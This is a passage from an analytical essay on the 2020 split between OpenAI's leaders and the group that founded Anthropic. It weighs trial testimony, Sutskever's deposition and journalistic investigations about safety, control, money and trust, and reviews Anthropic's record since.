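These answers concern Altman's character and do not explain why the group left. Molo was trying to discredit a witness, and Altman could not easily rebut an accusation of dishonesty that came without an example. Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court* reported that Altman's lawyers later complained of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but it was deciding Musk's claims, not whether the Amodeis had been right to distrust Altman.

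Altman's argument that OpenAI needed more money was stronger. He testified that OpenAI's success at the video game Dota 2 in 2017 had convinced the founders that they needed far more computing power. He and Brockman raised about $50 million from donors, but the work required hundreds of millions or even billions. Because of that shortfall, OpenAI created its for-profit arm and made a deal with Microsoft, whose investment eventually reached $13 billion.

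Dario Amodei's firm belief in scaling gave him good reason to accept this argument, and he says he had no objection to commercialization. Anthropic also became a business and raised billions. Amodei did tell Chang that he had learned at other companies to avoid a business model that conflicts with one's values, and that Anthropic preferred selling to businesses partly because consumer products tend to encourage addiction. But OpenAI's API was not a consumer app either, so his remarks probably explain Anthropic's later choices better than the quarrel in 2020.

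Brockman also testified. TechCentral.ie's *Musk was going to hit me, OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026) covered his account of a 2017 confrontation in which Musk demanded control of OpenAI and Brockman thought Musk might hit him. This was three years before the Amodeis left. Brockman's part in the later dispute comes up in Sutskever's testimony instead.

### Sutskever under oath

Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, testified under oath on 1 October 2025, ahead of the Musk trial. A LessWrong user posted part of the testimony as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever about a memo criticising Altman that he had written for the board. In the memo, he complained that Altman took no firm position when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired.

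Eddy asked Sutskever why he had blamed Altman for Amodei's efforts. Sutskever said he had blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's conditions. His overall sense was that the conditions were "not fair" and that Altman should have rejected them outright, but he added that he did not know them precisely.

This suggests a power struggle in which Amodei left because he could not get control of research or remove a co-founder. In 2022 he said he had wanted an organisation whose every strategic decision served one research bet, which could be a politer description of the same wish. He may also have acted from both principle and ambition, since someone who thinks a company's leaders are untrustworthy will naturally want some of them gone and more authority for himself.

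In the posted testimony, however, Sutskever did not say when Amodei made these demands, or that Amodei left because they were not met. Sutskever was also an interested party. He had titled that part of the memo "Dario versus Greg, Ilya", and if Amodei had been put in charge of all research, he would presumably have been in charge of Sutskever's. Sutskever also still had a financial stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. But he had urged the board to fire Altman, so he was hardly trying to protect him.

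Sutskever's memo also accused Altman of pitting Daniela Amodei against Mira Murati. Sutskever testified that his source was Murati, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Sutskever said in a deposition that he left OpenAI in 2024 because he had "a big new vision" that was better suited to a new company, which is nearly the same reason Amodei gave Fridman. In the same deposition, he confirmed that he had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". People who leave a company can talk about their vision while thinking very badly of its leaders, so Amodei's milder early interviews may have been incomplete without being false.

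He also testified that, in the days after the board fired Altman in November 2023, the board considered a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had suggested it. Both Amodeis joined a call with the board, where Anthropic was excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended. Drew pointed out in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that the deal could have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI. If the Amodeis were willing to consider returning once Altman was out, they probably objected more to OpenAI's leaders than to OpenAI itself. That willingness would also be consistent with having wanted to run OpenAI.

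### Who gives which reason

| Reason | Who offers it | Who denies or qualifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety practice | Both Amodeis, from 2022 onwards | Dario Amodei said in 2026 that disagreements over safety were not enough to make him leave |
| Commercial direction | Waters and Kruppa, in 2021 | Dario Amodei denies that the group objected to the Microsoft deal or to commercialization |
| Trust in leaders | Dario Amodei, openly from 2025 | Altman says he is honest; Daniela Amodei says the founders were not running away from anything |
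| Control of research | Sutskever's testimony points to it; the Amodeis' "focused research bet" is a milder version | Sutskever did not know Dario Amodei's conditions precisely and did not say they caused the split |

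## What investigations report, and where Clark's account differs

Journalists who have investigated the split describe it as angrier and more personal than the founders do in public. They report that OpenAI's executives fought for about three years over money, credit, honesty and who could work on which project. Safety was an issue in many of these fights but doesn't explain all of them. Clark is a minor figure in the reporting, though he gave one journalist his plainest remark so far about what went wrong at OpenAI.

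### The reporting and its sources

The *Financial Times* published the first of these reports in May 2021. Waters and Kruppa, citing two unnamed "people familiar with the split", wrote that the "schism" followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested. Their sentence, which Matuschak copied into a page of public notes titled *Anthropic AI*, places the quarrel after the deal but does not quite say that the deal caused it.

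Two books followed on the same day in May 2025. Keach Hagey wrote *The Optimist*, about Altman, with access to him and to many people around him. The Economist's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* reported that Karen Hao had no such access for *Empire of AI*, and described Hagey's book as more or less the authorised version but "no hagiography". For her account of the split, Hao drew at least partly on people who had left with Dario Amodei. That summer Alex Kantrowitz profiled Amodei for Big Technology (2025) after more than two dozen interviews, including one with Clark.

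Hagey returned to the subject in March 2026 with *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI*, published in the *Wall Street Journal*. She interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. Many of the details were new, but she seldom says which side supplied them.

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long *New Yorker* article on whether Altman can be trusted. They spoke to Altman and more than a hundred people close to him, according to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. Tech Brew reported that they also had memos by Sutskever and over 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while at OpenAI. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, reprinted many passages and thought the article mostly fair, though written to make things look suspicious. The notes are Amodei's own record of his quarrels, but he took them before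 Anthropic existed, so they are better evidence of what he thought at the time than his later interviews.

| Account | Main causes given | Clark's part |
|---|---|---|
| Waters and Kruppa, 2021 | OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's investment | Absent from the sentence on the cause |
| Hao, 2025 | Beliefs about AI risk, distrust of Altman, power | Among the first people Dario Amodei approached about leaving |
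| Big Technology, 2025 | Disagreement over how to run OpenAI, mutual dislike | Gave an interview about the disagreements |
| Hagey, 2026 | Safety, power, credit | Absent |
| Farrow and Marantz, 2026 | Distrust of Altman | Described Brockman's plan to raise money from governments |

### Selling AGI to governments

The earliest big fight was over money. In the fall of 2017, Hagey reports, Dario Amodei hired an ethics and policy adviser, who suggested that OpenAI could help AI companies coordinate with one another and eventually with the US government. This gave Brockman the idea that OpenAI could raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman said the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, so as not to destabilise the world order. That group includes Russia and China, and Amodei thought the idea was close to treason and considered quitting. The adviser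 was not Clark, who had joined OpenAI the year before.

Clark does appear in the *New Yorker* version, where he told Farrow and Marantz that Brockman wanted to set up "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". Each government would fear that its rivals were paying for AGI and would feel forced to pay too. Clark said the arrangement "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous".

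The two articles differ on how serious this was. Hagey writes that the idea briefly went around the office. Farrow and Marantz, citing several participants and documents from the time, report that executives grew more excited about it, discussed it with at least one potential donor and gave it up only after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman says he was not serious.

Clark knew about the plan and his description of it sounds critical, but he did not give it as a reason for leaving, and he stayed for another three years. Farrow and Marantz call him OpenAI's policy director at the time, although his April 2018 biography still described him as running strategy and communications, so it isn't clear that he had much say over the plan.

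### Quarrels among the executives

After Musk left OpenAI in early 2018, Altman took over. Hagey reports that Dario Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and that Altman did. Amodei then learned that Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all confirmed to the *New Yorker* that a pact like this existed, though Brockman called it informal and said Altman had volunteered it. Amodei complained of dishonesty in his 2025 and 2026 interviews but gave no examples. This is one of the better-documented examples, since all three men confirm the basic fact.

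The next dispute was over the language models. The researcher Alec Radford had laid the groundwork for the GPT series, and Brockman wanted to join the project. Dario Amodei, then research director, wanted to keep him off it. Daniela Amodei, who led the project with Radford, told Brockman he could not work on it and offered to step down rather than accept him. At a staff meeting, Dario listed reasons to keep Brockman out, including that Radford didn't want to work with him. According to Hagey, Radford was mortified and felt that senior executives were using his preferences to fight each other. Brockman and Altman reluctantly gave way.

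Amodei also felt that he got too little credit. In 2018 he was angry to discover that Brockman and Altman were going to meet Barack Obama and hadn't told him. When Altman made him vice-president of research the following year, Altman assured the board by email that Amodei would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, according to the email, Amodei had promised to stop disparaging other people's projects that he didn't believe in.

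A few months later Altman summoned both siblings and said they were plotting against him, because he believed they had been urging colleagues to complain about him to the board. He said he had heard this from another senior executive. Daniela brought in the executive, who said she knew nothing about it, and Altman then denied having said it. Farrow and Marantz tell much the same story, based on Dario Amodei's notes and a person briefed on the exchange. Altman told them that he remembered it slightly differently and had accused the Amodeis only of "political behavior". The two articles may not independently confirm each other, because Hagey could have relied on some of the same people.

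Hao reports that Dario Amodei and others in the group did discuss their concerns about Altman with individual board members. She describes these conversations as part of the run-up to their departure, so they may have come after the accusation. Boards exist partly to hear such concerns, but Altman had some reason to be nervous because one director, Holden Karnofsky, was Daniela Amodei's husband.

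By March 2020 things were so tense that Altman asked the executives to write reviews of one another. Brockman accused Daniela of abusing her power by inventing bureaucratic processes to get her way. She rebutted him point by point, and he eventually offered to withdraw the review.

### How the group left

Hao writes in her book that Dario Amodei first raised the idea of leaving with Jared Kaplan, a friend from graduate school who had led the scaling-laws work, and then with Daniela, Clark and a few others loyal to his views on AI safety. They decided they had to hurry, because each new generation of models would cost more to train and a group that waited might never catch up. "We're on a clock, you know?" one of them told her. This gives a more businesslike meaning to the founders' later talk of a "point of no return".

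Altman went to Dario Amodei's house to ask him to stay. According to Hagey, Amodei replied that he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. Sutskever described similar terms under oath, though he remembered Amodei wanting control of all research and Brockman's dismissal.

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo that divided AI companies into two kinds. "Market" companies, such as OpenAI, try to improve the world by building and selling products. A "public-good" company would do safety research and work on the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market, so he expected a good company to sell some products. That split is consistent with OpenAI's statement that December about a project with less product development. Big Technology also describes a memo on "M" and "P" companies,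 and reports that some colleagues found Amodei's long documents inspiring while others found them heavy-handed.

### Safety or control

In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of *Empire of AI*, Hao writes that Amodei and his co-founders "fundamentally disagreed" with Altman about how seriously to take the chance that AI would devastate civilisation. In her account, Amodei therefore saw Altman's habit of telling people what they wanted to hear as a danger to humanity as well as an ordinary management problem. Elsewhere in the book, she writes that the split was also about power, because Amodei wanted to develop AI according to his own values. Big Technology reported that some people at OpenAI saw his focus on safety as a way to take control of the company.

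These motives are difficult to separate. Deciding when to release a model is a safety decision, so someone who cares about safety has reason to want that authority. But some of what Amodei fought over had no obvious connection to safety. None of the reporting gives a safety reason for keeping Brockman off the language project, and being left out of a meeting with Obama was a personal slight. Safety alone doesn't fully explain why the executives, at least, left.

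Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has made a related charge, that Amodei thinks AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" and said he wants other companies to copy Anthropic's safety practices. That is a fair answer to Huang, but it doesn't settle whether Amodei wanted to run OpenAI in 2020.

Clark's remark to Big Technology bears on this question more than anything in his essays. He said the group had spent half its time "trying to convince other people of views that we held" and the other half working. This is a believable reason for leaving, and it would also explain why a new team inside OpenAI was not enough, since the team would have had to keep persuading the same people. But it fits either interpretation, because people who have to keep persuading their bosses both disagree with them and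 lack the power to settle the disagreement.

Clark has not publicly discussed Amodei's terms for staying or the fight over Brockman's role. He hasn't denied a struggle for control, so the investigations add to his account on these points without contradicting it. Hao's claim about the co-founders' shared beliefs may be less true of Clark than of Amodei. When Clark told Big Technology that anyone who assumes AI will become as smart as a person "can't help but be concerned" about safety, he was explaining Amodei's reasoning. He has since said that he expected less progress than some colleagues did.

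### Microsoft and the turn to products

Dario Amodei denies that the group left because of the Microsoft deal or a dislike of selling AI, but the *New Yorker* reporting suggests that the deal did a lot of damage. OpenAI's charter had a "merge-and-assist" clause, which said the company might stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to AGI and help it instead. In the passages that thezvi reprints, Amodei gives Altman a ranked list of safety demands for the deal, with preserving this clause at the top, and Altman agrees. In June 2019, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger.

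Amodei recalled, "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed." He confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud and then got another colleague to confirm it. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

Hao describes a similar grievance about GPT-3. Amodei had argued that OpenAI should scale its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, to gain a lead and time to work on safety. In June 2020 OpenAI announced the API. The people who later left believed that Altman had already decided on both the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 while letting opponents think they still had a say. According to Fortune's (2025) account of her book, the Amodei siblings described his tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse".

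These complaints are about the terms of the deal, the timing of the release and Altman's honesty, so they don't contradict Amodei's denial. He also stayed about eighteen months after the deal and used a Microsoft supercomputer to train GPT-3. But someone who thought the deal had betrayed most of the charter can't have regarded it as a side issue, though Amodei's flat "False" to Lex Fridman makes it sound like one.

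Clark has not blamed Microsoft or the API in his public explanations, and he has not endorsed Amodei's denial. He ran the cautious release of GPT-2, so he may well have had strong opinions about selling its successor a year later, but none of the investigations reports any.

### Clark's own part in it

No reporter says Clark was present when the executives shouted at each other. Reporters name the Amodeis, Altman, Brockman and Radford as participants in the fights over the language project, the reviews and the supposed plot. Clark was a director who probably reported to Daniela Amodei, so he may have heard about much of this second-hand.

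Clark was involved in the dispute, though. He said "we" when he talked about the time spent on persuasion, and Big Technology describes him as a close colleague of Dario Amodei. It reports that some people called Amodei's circle at OpenAI "the pandas", because he loves the animal, and that this group and OpenAI's leaders came to dislike each other intensely. Clark evidently shared the group's disagreements, but whether he shared the dislike is unknown. In early 2023 he reviewed a draft of Altman's essay "Planning for AGI and Beyond", so he and OpenAI were still in working contact. Karnofsky reviewed it too, so the review is weak evidence of friendship.

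In Hao's account, Amodei had the idea and brought it to people he trusted, with Clark among the first, which supports the importance Clark gives to his colleagues. There is less evidence that Clark's policy work led him to leave. The investigations describe no fight over OpenAI's policy team or over Clark's interest in measuring AI systems. In his 2021 notices, Clark explained what he wanted to work on next, but he could have been happy with his own job and still have thought the company was making bad decisions.

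Clark also told Big Technology that Anthropic had felt "inevitable" to insiders: "We've done scaling laws. We could see the path to the models getting good." This closely resembles the anonymous line in the founders' film about seeing it "in front of us in 2020", which makes it somewhat more likely that Clark said that too.

### Anthropic's record since

Critics who worry about the dangers of AI argue that Anthropic's founders helped start the race they now warn about. Amodei's team received 50–60% of OpenAI's computing power to build GPT-3, which was about a hundred times larger than GPT-2. Some colleagues wanted to scale up gradually, but Amodei, according to Hao, insisted on using all ten thousand chips in Microsoft's new supercomputer at once. In January 2020 he, Kaplan and other future co-founders published the scaling laws, which made them available to competitors. DeepMind later put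 more resources into language models, partly because of GPT-3.

The critics also complain that the founders built the kind of company they had left. Eric Schmidt, one of Anthropic's first investors, told Big Technology that Amodei had promised to run a very small company, "which he did not", and that it was now "a normal company". Anthropic had originally tried to stay below 150 employees. By July 2025 its annualised revenue was nearly $4.5 billion, and by March 2026, Hagey reports, it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It is hard to see how that business could be only 25% market. Hao concludes that Anthropic came to differ from OpenAI in style but not in substance. An OpenAI spokesperson similarly told Big Technology that OpenAI's decisions on partnerships, releases and funding had become standard, "including at Anthropic".

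According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, the founders reply that powerful AI is coming whether or not people who care about safety build it. They argue that if they stayed out, only less careful companies would be developing frontier models. They also say that safety research needs strong models to work on, and that a leading company can start Amodei's "race to the top".

The argument about research is the most convincing of these. In 2019, before he had a company to defend, Amodei told Hao that he wanted a model "strong enough that we can really have a meaningful conversation about human values". This is a reason to have a large model, but selling one needs a further argument about money.

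Hao disputes the claim that the technology was coming anyway. She argues that neither Google nor Chinese companies spent on anything like this scale until ChatGPT showed there was a market, and that even DeepMind's early interest came partly from a memo that the researcher Geoffrey Irving brought from OpenAI. If she is right, the founders sped up AI while they were at OpenAI. Her argument is weaker against their decision to leave, because by December 2020 GPT-3 existed, customers were using it, and OpenAI was going to build a successor with or without them.

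The record on influence is mixed. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards as models become more capable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own policies, though the British government had also asked companies for them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes tested each other's models for safety before release. But Anthropic's policy is voluntary, and the company has rewritten it. Anthropic had promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it had a model that needed the third. In May 2025 it released such a model without publicly defining the fourth level, and said that a later version of the policy had replaced the promise.

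Anthropic's dealings with the US military are similarly hard to interpret. It began supplying defence and intelligence agencies through the contractor Palantir in 2024. But when it fought with the Pentagon in early 2026 over how the military uses AI, a company that cared only about sales would probably have given in. Anthropic did not, and the government barred it from Pentagon business while OpenAI announced a deal for classified work.

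The critics' arguments apply less to Clark's stated reasons than to Amodei's memo. In 2021 Clark said that he wanted to measure AI systems and give governments more information, and Anthropic does publish research of that kind. Anthropic's response to SB 1047, a California safety bill from 2024, is more awkward for him. The company, whose policy work Clark led, opposed the original version, asked legislators to remove pre-harm enforcement, and gave the bill weak support only after amendments. Critics thought the company was avoiding accountability. Clark had expressed similar doubts about strict rules in his GPT-2 essay that June, so the position fits what he believed by then. He has never said that he left OpenAI because companies could not be trusted to make these decisions for themselves, which would be harder to reconcile with Anthropic's position on the bill.
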